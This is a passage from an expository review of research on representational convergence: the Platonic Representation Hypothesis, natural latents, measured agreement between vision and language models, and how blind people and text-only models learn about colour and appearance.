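If all eight items are equally common, each sensor's reading carries two bits, but the readings share only one bit, the value of *z*. A better ultraviolet receptor would give sensor X more information about *u* but would not increase the information the two readings share. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) proves more generally that if two inputs consist of a shared factor and independent private factors, the shared factor alone determines their mutual information.

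In a preliminary test, Huh and colleagues used a language model to shorten detailed descriptions of images to various lengths. The longer descriptions had representations more similar to those of the images. This fits the idea of a cap, but it doesn't show that mutual information sets the level, and nobody has derived a formula that converts bits into a similarity score. There may be no formula that works for every measure. For example, sensors X and Y share one bit, but their nearest-neighbour score is 0 when it uses one neighbour and 1 when it uses three.

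The cap may not matter for some purposes. Huh and colleagues point to CLIP, a model that learns only what images and captions share but still does well on many purely visual tasks. However, such a representation will fail at tasks that depend on information private to one input. For example, if a rewarding flower differed from an empty one only in its ultraviolet patterns, a learner that kept only what vision shares with echolocation could not tell them apart.

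### Three pressures towards agreement

The PMI derivation describes where learners might end up, but not why real models would get there. Huh and colleagues propose three reasons:

- **Many tasks.** Every task rules out some representations. Fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten, so general-purpose models have less room to differ.
- **Capacity.** If there is one best representation, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it. Two small models may settle on different approximations.
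- **Simplicity.** A large model could fit the same data in many complicated ways, but neural networks tend to find simple solutions. Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to be stronger in larger models, which would leave fewer likely solutions.

These are hypotheses, and they work best when the models have the same information. With different sensors, the first pressure can make models less alike, because a task that depends on *u* forces learner X to represent *u*, which learner Y cannot do. Extra capacity brings each learner closer to the best representation of its own input, which is different for X and Y. Simplicity would favour agreement if it led both learners to drop their private properties, but they could do so only if they didn't need them.

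Huh and colleagues also accept that specialized systems might not converge at all. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may benefit little from using the same representation.

### Natural latents

The second argument applies even to learners with different similarity spaces. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a model of the same environment. Their models contain *latent variables*, hidden quantities that explain what the agents observe. Alice and Bob may use quite different latent variables and still make identical predictions. The question is when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

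The theorem concerns two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and uses three conditions:

- **Agreement on observables.** Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂.
- **Mediation.** Once you know the latent variable, *X*₁ tells you nothing more about *X*₂, and vice versa. If you know how biased a die is, for example, one set of rolls does not help you predict the next.
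- **Redundancy.** You can work out the latent variable from *X*₁ alone or from *X*₂ alone. A bicycle's colour is redundant in this sense if any small patch of a photograph of it reveals the colour.

A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. You can measure it in any reasonably large part of the container, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about the details of one part from the details of a distant part.

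The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Let Λ be a mediator and *R* a redundant variable. Suppose you were still unsure whether *R* was 0 or 1 after learning Λ. Because *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once Λ is known, *X*₁ would sometimes indicate 0 while *X*₂ indicated 1. But redundancy means they always indicate the same value, so Λ must determine *R*.

Alice can guarantee translation if and only if her latent variable is natural. If it is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent variable, which is a mediator by assumption, determines it. Conversely, Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent variable, since it trivially accounts for everything *X*₁ has to do with *X*₂, or he could use *X*₂. To guarantee translation, Alice's variable must be a function of each, so it must be redundant.

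The guarantee holds in only one direction, so Bob's variable may contain much that Alice's does not. Bob can even meet the theorem's conditions by storing the raw observation *X*₁, without forming any abstraction. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition, which they do not prove, is that systems with limited bandwidth will tend to use natural latents because these are the smallest variables that meet those conditions.

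### Applying the theorem to two sensors

Let *X*₁ be the reading of sensor X and *X*₂ the reading of sensor Y for the same item. If all eight items are equally common, *z*, *u* and *v* are independent. Either reading reveals *z*, so *z* is redundant. Once you know *z*, one reading adds only *u* and the other adds only *v*. Neither helps to predict the other, so *z* is also a mediator. That makes *z* a natural latent. The properties *u* and *v* are private, because each is missing from one reading.

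The format of the readings makes no difference, so one sensor could report sounds and the other colours. In *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022) show that if two inputs each combine a shared factor with independent private factors, the shared factor is exactly what the inputs have in common, even after any reversible transformation of either input.

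Information theorists studied the same structure in the 1970s. In *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, Karakasis and Saad (2026) explain two definitions from that work. Gács and Körner looked for the richest variable that can be computed from each observation separately. Wyner looked for the variable that explains the dependence between the observations while carrying as little information as possible. The mutual information between the observations is at least the information in the first variable and at most the information in the second. All three amounts are equal only when the first variable accounts for all the dependence, which is the case of an exact natural latent.

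A small amount of noise can eliminate an exact natural latent. If sensor Y misread *z* at random for 1% of items, the readings would still share about 0.92 bits, but no variable could be read perfectly from both, so the Gács–Körner quantity would drop from one bit to zero. Wentworth and Lorell therefore prove a version of their theorem that tolerates errors. In this case, any perfect mediator would still leave at most about 0.16 bits of uncertainty about *z*, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip.

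A more serious problem arises if the private properties are related. Suppose that *u* and *v* match in 90% of items, perhaps because flowers that reflect ultraviolet light tend to be hollow. Then *z* no longer accounts for all the dependence between the readings, because *u* and *v* share another 0.53 bits. Adding *u* to the latent variable would fix this, but sensor Y would be left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about *u*. Neither *z* alone nor *z* with *u* is close to a natural latent. Properties of real objects are often related in this way, so many things that two senses both carry information about will not meet the conditions.

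### Agents that have only one of the sensors

A larger gap between the theorem and the animals is that Alice and Bob both know how *X*₁ and *X*₂ vary together. An agent with only sensor X gets no readings from sensor Y, so it cannot learn this joint distribution. It encounters four equally common combinations of *z* and *u*, so it cannot tell from their frequencies that *z* is the more important property. Kleinman and colleagues' method for finding shared factors also requires paired readings from both sources.

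An animal that uses two senses at once, such as a bumblebee that sees and touches a flower, does get paired readings.

Agents with one sensor might get around the problem by comparing readings from different times. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture *X*₁ and *X*₂ as separated in time or space, and one of their examples is a system where some features stay fixed while the rest get scrambled. The fixed features are then approximately a natural latent between an early observation and a late one. If *z* stayed fixed while *u* and *v* changed at random between visits, an agent with sensor X and an agent with sensor Y could each discover *z* independently.

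But private properties are often permanent too. If a petal always reflects ultraviolet light, the natural latent across X's visits is *z* and *u* together, while for Y it is *z* and *v*. Both contain *z*, but neither agent can tell from its own data which part is shared. The translation guarantee does not apply either, because the agents predict different observations. Someone with access to both sensors could confirm that both agents track *z*, but the theorem does not imply that both must track *z*.

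### Can a change of sensor remove any abstraction?

*Abstractions are not Natural*, an online essay, argues that systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. In its example, two systems have the same goals and surroundings, but one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera, so only the first will form an abstraction for "blue". The essay challenges defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis to name an abstraction that no change to the sensors or goals would remove, and predicts that none exists.

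Defenders could respond by limiting the hypothesis to systems with similar sensors, but according to the essay, they would then need similar exceptions for systems with different environments, constraints and goals. With enough exceptions, the hypothesis would mean only that identical systems form identical abstractions.

In the main reply, a commenter rejects most of these exceptions. The commenter agrees that the systems must share an environment, but argues that they don't need similar sensors. The more their sensors differ, the more capable the systems must be before they converge. People cannot see ultraviolet, infrared or radio waves, but all three became useful abstractions as human capabilities grew. On this view, an environment has a specific set of natural abstractions, and weaker agents use only some of them. An agent could manage without these abstractions, but it would need enormously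 more computation or data.

The essay is right about fixed sensors. If sensor X could not detect *z*, its readings would share no information with Y's, and no amount of intelligence would recover *z* from them. The reply is about agents that can get information in other ways. People learned about radio waves by building instruments that turn them into something visible or audible, which amounts to adding a sensor. It is reasonable to expect this of a civilization, or of an AI system that can run its own experiments, but much less so of a bee or a model that learns from a fixed set of images.

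The challenge to name an abstraction that survives every change may also be too demanding. A designer can always build a sensor that misses a given property, but more kinds of sensor can detect solid shape, for example, than colour. An abstraction could therefore be more or less natural, depending on how many kinds of sensor can detect it.

Even then, a wide range of minds might have no single abstraction in common. Karakasis and Saad describe three sources of information, where the first contains *p* and *q*, the second *q* and *r*, and the third *r* and *p*. Each pair shares one variable, but no variable appears in all three. As more sources are added, the part common to all of them can't grow, and the amount of information needed to explain every connection between them can't shrink.

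### Same groups, different distances

Together, the arguments support the claim that two learners with different sensors can share a category if both sensors detect it reliably and something in each learner's own experience makes it worth representing, such as its persistence over time or its use in many tasks. For the category *z* to be a natural latent between the sensors, their other readings must also be unrelated to each other once *z* is known. Neither argument shows that capable learners will share abstractions regardless of their inputs.

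Even these conditions guarantee little about similarity. A natural latent is unique only up to a change of labels. Suppose the shared variable has five values: flower, leaf, stem, rock and water. Two learners could sort every item into the same five groups, while one places stems close to leaves and the other places them close to rocks. The theorem covers which items belong together, but not how far apart the groups are or how items are arranged within them. Agreement on those distances needs a further assumption, such as the one-to-one observation in the derivation by Huh and colleagues.

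## What vision models and language models have in common

Comparing a model trained only on pictures with one trained only on text is a natural way to test whether separate learners arrive at the same similarity space. The mathematical arguments don't settle the question, because a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. Researchers have therefore had to measure how much the two kinds of model agree, and the result depends heavily on how detailed the comparison is.

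### The Wikipedia experiment

Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models from three families. They then compared the models at their best-matching layers using the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which is the share of each item's ten closest neighbours on which two models agree.

The researchers also measured how well each language model predicted ordinary web text. The better a model predicted, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. The matching scores reached about 0.16 out of 1, which means about 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. CLIP, which had learned from pictures and captions together, matched the language models best. Its scores fell after it was trained further to sort pictures into fixed categories.

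Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more of a set of 19 visual tasks also had representations more similar to one another.

Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead of using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which had shown only a very weak trend. They argued that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be important. They left open whether a score of 0.16 indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

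### Ten neighbours among 15 million

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the same 1,024 pairs but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. They mainly compared DINOv2, a vision model trained on pictures without captions, with the language model OpenLLaMA. The score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with the original collection to 0.008 with 15 million pictures and captions from the web, and the score for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

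A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, because two random sets of ten from 15 million would almost never overlap. But identical representations would score 1 in a collection of any size. In the examples the researchers inspected, most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates they had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

Comparing ten nearest neighbours is a stricter test in a larger collection because they make up a smaller share of it. Among 1,024 items, the nearest ten are about 1% of the collection. Suppose one item is a photograph of a car and the collection contains a handful of other vehicles. Those vehicles will probably be among its nearest neighbours in both models, even if the models rank them differently, because nothing else is as similar. Among 15 million items, there are thousands of cars. The nearest neighbours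 in the vision model may now be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in the language model are captions about the same make of car. Both sets are reasonable, but they don't overlap, as with the two sensors in the earlier eight-item example.

The test stays equally strict if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection. Koepke and colleagues therefore also compared the closest 1% of items, which is 150,000 neighbours in a collection of 15 million, and this score stayed about the same at every collection size. The 2026 result that neighbour agreement remains after correcting for chance also came from the closest 1%, so Koepke and colleagues interpret it as agreement about broad groups.

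The researchers also compared models of the same modality, in collections of up to a million items, to check whether any two models would disagree when picking ten items from millions of similar ones. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA shared their nearest neighbour for about 60% of items at every collection size, and two sizes of DINOv2 did so for 35% to 45%. Agreement between DINOv2 and CLIP, which come from different families, also held up far better than agreement between vision and language models. As the collections grew, same-modality scores fell by a factor of two at most, while the score across modalities fell by a factor of 50. Using larger models, different layers or 500-word captions did not prevent the cross-modality fall.

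### Broad and fine structure

The Wikipedia pictures have no category labels, so Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Google's Gemini model wrote descriptions of the photographs for the language models to process. The researchers compared the agreement between vision and language models with the agreement between pairs of vision models, which they treated as a realistic maximum.

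Vision and language models reached 83% to 92% of that maximum on CKA, but only 51% to 58% on representational similarity analysis (RSA). CKA depends mostly on large differences, while this form of RSA ranks all the distances, so their representations seem to match better on large differences than on small ones.

The agreement was strongest in the few directions along which each model's representations varied most. The researchers reduced the representations to those directions, then added the others back. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, RSA peaked at 0.75 with only three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. The other directions considerably changed each model's own ordering of distances and largely matched between two models of the same modality, so they were not just noise. In tests with 12 language models, RSA peaked at three directions in 23 of 24 cases.

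When the researchers compared only photographs from the same category, vision and language models reached 77% to 85% of the agreement between vision models. When they averaged each category into a single point and compared the categories, vision and language models scored 0.79, while the least similar pair of vision models scored 0.94. That is at most 84% of the agreement between vision models, so by this measure the shortfall was about as large between categories as within them. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse structure but organize fine structure differently. The three-direction test and the growing collections support this conclusion, but the models do share some detail, and they agree only partly on broad structure.

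Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, also found that the shared structure takes up only part of each representation, though more than three directions. On the Wikipedia pairs, they could reduce language models' representations from thousands of dimensions to about 100 without losing much neighbour agreement, but the agreement collapsed under much stronger compression. Choosing the closest 1% of items evidently requires more shared information than a few broad divisions provide.

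### Are the captions to blame?

A language model can't represent what its caption leaves out, so poor captions might explain the gap. Koepke and colleagues tested this by varying the length of Gemini's descriptions. Longer descriptions increased agreement between vision and language models, but it levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between vision models. The language models agreed with each other at every length, so they were not simply failing to process the longer texts. The plateau suggests that missing detail isn't the whole explanation. However, Gemini chose what to include, and even a long description omits a great deal, so some important visual information may never have reached the language models.

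Real pictures also have many possible captions. When the researchers gave each picture 11 captions instead of one, the ten-neighbour score fell from 0.110 to 0.008. This fall has a more ordinary cause than the similar-looking one in the larger collections. A caption's nearest neighbours are now other captions of the same picture, while the picture has no duplicates, so its nearest neighbours are different pictures. CKA and RSA hardly changed, and Koepke and colleagues accept that the fall reflects a limitation of the neighbour measure.

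Averaging several captions of the same image raises the measured similarity between vision and language models. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) treats a caption as a noisy measurement of a scene, since each writer mentions different things. Averaging a model's representations of several captions should cancel some of that noise. Kutlu compared DINOv2 with 16 language models on photographs that each had five captions by different people. The BLOOM models scored lower than the rest. For the other 11 models, CKA ranged from 0.27 to 0.52 with one caption and from 0.55 to 0.62 with the average of five. With an unlimited number of captions, it was estimated to reach 0.64 to 0.67.

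After this correction, DINOv2's best agreement with another vision model was only 0.058 higher than its average agreement with three large language models. Kutlu had decided in advance to count a gap as genuine only if it was clearly above 0.05. The margin of error ran from 0.045 to 0.072, so the result was inconclusive. Much of the apparent gap in CKA may therefore come from using single captions. Because CKA mainly reflects large differences, this result is compatible with the evidence that vision and language models organize detail differently.

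Caption noise can also distort comparisons between language models. With single captions, a small model with 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) matched DINOv2 better than models with about seven billion. It did so because it represented different captions of the same scene more consistently. On a set of video clips, the small model fell behind two of the three large models once Kutlu corrected for the noise.

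### Do better language models still match better?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that agreement will keep rising as models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models, 19 from the original study and 36 newer ones. They used the original Wikipedia pairs and fitted a straight line relating test performance to neighbour agreement for the 19 older models, then measured how well it predicted the newer models' scores. In the table, 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than guessing the newer models' average, and a negative number is worse than that.

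| Test of the language model | Fit for the older models | Prediction for the newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting Wikipedia text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| Logical reasoning (LogiQA2) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend partly continued for the two tests closest to what language models learn to do in training, but agreement levelled off for the other four. Extra training in following instructions or reasoning did not explain this, because newer models without it showed the same pattern. However, the vision models stayed the same, which may have limited how high the scores could go. The researchers tried four sizes of DINOv2 and agreement levelled off with each, but they did not test vision and language models that improved together.

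Herbst and colleagues replied that the choice of captions matters. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model. On the Wikipedia pairs, the language models' general knowledge correlated with neighbour agreement at 0.46. On pictures with long, careful descriptions written by people, the correlation was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 when they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Performance on science questions correlated more strongly, at 0.73, while arithmetic showed no significant relationship. Short, noisy Wikipedia captions therefore seem to hide part of the trend.

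This reply does not fully answer Koepke and colleagues. A correlation across older and newer models can be positive even if the newest have stopped improving. Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, which tests broad agreement. In the collection of a million Wikipedia pictures, Koepke and colleagues found that better language models still had clearly higher scores for the closest 1% of neighbours, but not for the closest ten. So far, the evidence that capability increases agreement comes from broad comparisons like these.

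Besides capability, the training objective can also raise the score. Balestriero and LeCun applied their method of pairing descriptions of the same image to a text model with 109 million parameters. The model scored 0.184 on the original Wikipedia test, above the 0.154 scored by Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger. CLIP's text encoder scored 0.124. The small model had the advantage of training on descriptions already matched by image, but its result shows that a training objective can raise this score more than a very large increase in size.

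The trend is weaker outside still pictures. Koepke and colleagues found that better language models matched a video model only slightly more closely, and an audio model no more closely. They suggest the audio captions may have been too brief. As the collections grew to 100,000 items, both comparisons followed the earlier pattern: agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell, while agreement on the closest 1% stayed stable.

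### How the choice of pictures changes the score

Vision and language models agree much more on some pictures than on others. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) used the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. They rotated the representations of four vision models to fit each other as closely as possible, then measured how far apart the models still placed each picture. On pictures where the vision models agreed with each other, they also agreed more with language models, up to twice as much in some model pairings.

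The effect held even without picking extreme cases. Agreement with all 12 language models rose when the researchers removed the quarter of pictures that the vision models disagreed about most, and fell when they removed the quarter with the least disagreement. The researchers have not yet identified what the agreed-on pictures have in common. The pictures may have an obvious subject that almost any caption would mention.

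Scores also vary between whole collections of images and captions. Herbst and colleagues found a top score of 0.143 between one vision model and one language model on the Wikipedia pairs, but scores above 0.3 on two sets of pictures with captions written for the purpose. The models in those pairings were trained separately, yet matched better than CLIP's own image and text encoders. Models of the same modality scored about 0.5. Huh and colleagues' figure of 0.16 therefore partly reflects the Wikipedia captions, and nobody can say how similar two models are without specifying the items. Christopher Wolfram, who studies similarity between language models, made this point to Quanta Magazine, asking what would happen with "some weirder dataset".

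### Evidence for finer agreement

Two studies suggest that vision and language models share more than broad categories. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) measured how well a linear formula could predict one model's representations from the other's. It used 1,000 written prompts, each with two computer-generated pictures and a record of which picture a person had preferred. In every pairing of models, the formula predicted better when the prompts were matched with the preferred pictures.

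The link also depended on what the pictures showed. Turning photographs grey or tilting them by 15 degrees did not noticeably weaken it, but removing either the objects or the background did. Scrambling the words of a caption made the language model's representations harder to predict from the picture.

He and colleagues conclude that the models capture subtle distinctions that people also make. In many cases, the preference result may have a simpler explanation. If the prompt is "a dog on a beach" and one picture lacks the beach, people will probably prefer the other, and a model needs only broad categories to tell the pictures apart. The formula was also fitted to matched pairs, so it could use whatever the two models shared and ignore the rest, whereas neighbour scores involve no such fitting.

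Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, argue that researchers have been comparing the wrong thing. Two models might place dogs and cats in different positions but still agree on the direction from one to the other. Shang and colleagues tested 25 vision models and 19 language models. They put each pair of models into a common format and found the one rotation that best lined up their representations of some items. They then used other items to calculate two scores, where *a* and *b* are the two models' representations of items *i* and *j*:

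position score = cos(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ)

direction score = cos(*a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ, *b*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)

Each score is 1 when the two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers compared single pictures and captions, and concepts, such as "dog", averaged over many examples.

| Models compared | Single items: position | Single items: direction | Concepts: position | Concepts: direction |
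|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and vision | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Language and language | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Vision and language | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

Directions matched better than positions in every comparison. Untrained networks had direction scores near zero, so the agreement came from learning. DINO models, which were trained without captions, matched a Llama language model almost as well as CLIP did.

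Part of the advantage may arise because the position score includes each model's average representation, a fixed offset that cancels out when one item is subtracted from another. The agreement across modalities is also modest. A score of 0.31 corresponds to an angle of about 72 degrees, where 90 would mean no relationship. Most random pairs of items are quite different, so the directions between them mainly reflect broad structure. Shang and colleagues did not separately test pairs from the same category, where the neighbour results suggest the models would disagree most. The improvement from single items to concepts also fits the view that the models agree best once individual details are averaged out.

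### Isola and Efros on what matters

Alexei Efros, one of the researchers behind the larger collections, advised three of the four people who proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. He told Quanta Magazine that the pictures and captions in the Wikipedia test contained very similar information by design. He added that much of what people encounter is harder to translate, which is why they visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue.

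Phillip Isola, the hypothesis's senior author, finds cases where models converge more compelling than cases where they may not. He thinks that science looks for universals, and that a list of the ways models differ explains less than an account of what they share. He has a point about the original result. Nobody designed vision and language models to match, so even 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten need an explanation, which a list of differences would not provide.

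But the hypothesis also predicts that the models are converging on one representation, so their differences in detail should shrink as they improve. No such shrinkage appeared in the tests with a million pictures, at least when only the language models improved. Efros's attention to differences is more useful for testing this prediction, because both sides would predict agreement on broad groups.

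### The resemblance to animals

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an organism can sense and act on, as that organism perceives it. Koepke and colleagues use the term to describe their result, saying that vision and language models have overlapping Umwelten, which share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

The pattern resembles the one in animals. Monkey and human brains both separated animate from inanimate things, but showed no detectable match in which human faces they represented as most alike. A bat and a bee can both find a cardón flower, but a change in its ultraviolet colour would matter only to an animal that can see ultraviolet.

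This resemblance does not show that the two patterns have a common cause. Any two systems that share a few large distinctions will agree on broad groups, wherever those distinctions came from. In the eight-item example, a single shared property was enough. Monkeys and humans may have inherited their broad categories from a common ancestor, whereas language and vision models may have got theirs from the people who wrote the text and took the photographs.

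The disagreements could also have different causes. The monkeys and humans looked at the same photographs with similar eyes, so their disagreement about faces probably arose in later processing. A vision model and a language model, by contrast, start with different information about the same scene.

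## What language carries over from sight

Unlike a camera image, which can be recorded with no one looking, text exists only because someone perceived or thought something and put it into words. Huh and colleagues allow for this in their account of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, where a sentence about a scene can come from an image of it or from another measurement, such as touch. A language model's input is therefore a product of human perception, so text is a poor example of a separate sensor.

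Writers leave out most of what they see, but they also add their own judgments of what is alike. Of the three invented flowers described earlier, A and B differ only in how much ultraviolet light they reflect. An ultraviolet camera would easily distinguish them, but people see no difference. They would therefore use the same colour word for both, and a model trained on their writing would have no basis for separating the two.

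In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that separately trained systems share structure but reject the conclusion that this structure belongs to a fundamental level of reality. The structure might instead come from the training algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from the conditions on Earth in which people produce all the data.

### How word counts can preserve colour similarity

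Suppose that a collection of text contains three colour words, which appear near four other words this many times:

| | fire | sunset | sea | ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| orange | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| blue | 1 | 2 | 8 | 7 |

The similarity between two rows can be measured by treating them as vectors and taking the cosine of the angle between them. This gives 0.96 for red and orange, and 0.32 for red and blue. Fires and sunsets come in both red and orange, so both words turn up near "fire" and "sunset". Their rows can therefore be similar even if nobody writes that red resembles orange or uses the two words together.

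Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether real text preserves colour similarity in this way. They took the 18 most common colour names from a survey in which 51 English speakers named 330 colour samples. They placed each name in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance corresponds to the difference people perceive, and compared these distances with the similarities between the same words in language models.

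In template sentences that were identical except for the colour word, the rank correlation between BERT and CIELAB peaked at 0.24. This means that, given two random pairs of colours, BERT and CIELAB would rank the same pair as more alike about 62% of the time. Simple counts of neighbouring words reached 0.17 at best. Larger versions of BERT scored higher than smaller ones, and the smallest scored 0.08.

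The limited agreement came mostly from broad clusters. Violet, for instance, was close to purple and pink in both spaces and far from olive and black, but the order of colours within a cluster did not consistently match. Warm colours also matched better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues suggest that people communicate more efficiently about warm colours, which are more common on the objects they care about than in the background. If so, the text reflects people's interests as well as their eyesight.

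Huh and colleagues extended the comparison to pictures by calculating how often colours occur together in a set of small photographs. The colour space they built from those statistics had roughly the same layout as CIELAB and the colour spaces of language models. This is the best illustration of their theory, because the same rule (place things together if they occur together) gave similar results in two modalities. But their claim that distances in language models "closely mirror" human perception is generous for a rank correlation of about 0.25. The two kinds of co-occurrence may also have different causes. Colours probably occur together in photographs partly because shading varies smoothly across a surface, which has little to do with how people use words.

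Newer language models' representations of colour still match human perception only weakly. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, gave five text-only models the names that people had typed for colours. They compared the models' representations with CIELAB, a colour space designed to reflect human perception, using CKA, a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. In samples of 122 English names, the models' scores peaked at 0.20 to 0.26 and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. In three models, the peak was in the stored word vectors, before the first processing layer.

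Colour names matched much better when they contained a basic colour word. In the four models tested on the full English set, names like "bright red" peaked at 0.31 to 0.40, while names without a basic colour word, like "dull teal", peaked at 0.07 to 0.10. A simple readout could still distinguish warm colours from cool ones with up to 96.7% accuracy, so the broad division is present even though the full layout matches poorly.

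Representations of the same colours in different languages agreed much better with each other (0.60 to 0.71 before the first processing layer) than with CIELAB. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language that is partly universal but only weakly perceptual. Some of the agreement between languages could come from spelling, since related languages share many word fragments.

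### Colour for people who have never seen it

People blind from birth can learn about colour through language. Many know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, according to *Consensus Paper* (2023), a review of research on abstract concepts. In Barilari, de Heering and colleagues' *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (2018), people blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly.

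In *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, Van Paridon and Lupyan investigated where such associations might come from. They reanalysed an experiment in which 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people rated nine colour words on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. The blind participants varied more among themselves, but the two groups gave similar ratings overall. A simple word model trained only on fiction predicted the ratings of both groups, with standardized effects of 0.40 for the sighted and 0.33 for the blind.

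The researchers then deleted parts of the fiction and retrained the model. Removing every sentence that contained both a colour word and a word from one of the scales, about 1% of the text, made almost no difference. They then asked 100 other people for a word that linked each colour to each adjective, such as "banana" for yellow and ripe. Removing the sentences with the most common links, 31% of the text, weakened the predictions substantially. The loss of text alone doesn't explain this, because a different filter removed 80% of the sentences and weakened the predictions less.

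The associations therefore seem to depend on indirect connections, as in the invented table, where red is linked to ripe because both are linked to tomatoes. This shows that a simple learner can extract the information from text, but not that blind people extract it in the same way.

### Inferring what an animal looks like

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put both in the same pile, and correlated the results between groups. They also scored how easily sighted people could describe their piles, giving higher scores when people used fewer words and chose the same ones.

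| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. The blind participants did worst on colour. They should have done best on it if they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, because a colour takes only a word or two to describe. Colour is hard to infer, though. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but knowing that a polar bear is a bear isn't enough to infer that it is white.

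The mistakes fit this account. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, while 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. More than half said that sharks have scales, while most sighted people said skin. In this case inference was more accurate than sight, because sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

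An older explanation, from Locke, is that blind people can understand descriptions of shape because they have felt shapes, but have no experience to attach to a colour word. Kim and colleagues could not rule this out. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful...*, offer a simpler possibility, that the language blind people hear may not help them much in learning the typical colours of animals.

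The blind and sighted groups also agreed on coarse distinctions but differed on finer ones. Both separated birds, land mammals and sea creatures, but only the sighted group separated gorillas, bears and sloths from other four-legged animals by shape. Both ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group consistently ranked bears as larger than cows.

### How many colours a book has

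Some facts about colour can be inferred from what an object is for. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours 60 manufactured objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and only one object in each pair benefits from being colourful.

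On average, a sighted person's estimates had a correlation of 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, compared with 0.59 for a blind person's. Estimates from a text-only version of GPT-4 had a correlation of about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. Blind and sighted people both estimated more colours for objects that others had rated as benefiting from them, with similar correlations (0.82 and 0.84).

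Hauptman and colleagues argue that blind people reason from the maker's intentions. Their participants often gave explanations of this kind, for example that colours in a fairy tale book catch a child's attention. But such explanations are weak evidence of where an answer came from. GPT-4 had never seen an instruction manual, but it explained its estimate by describing what most of the ones "I've seen" look like.

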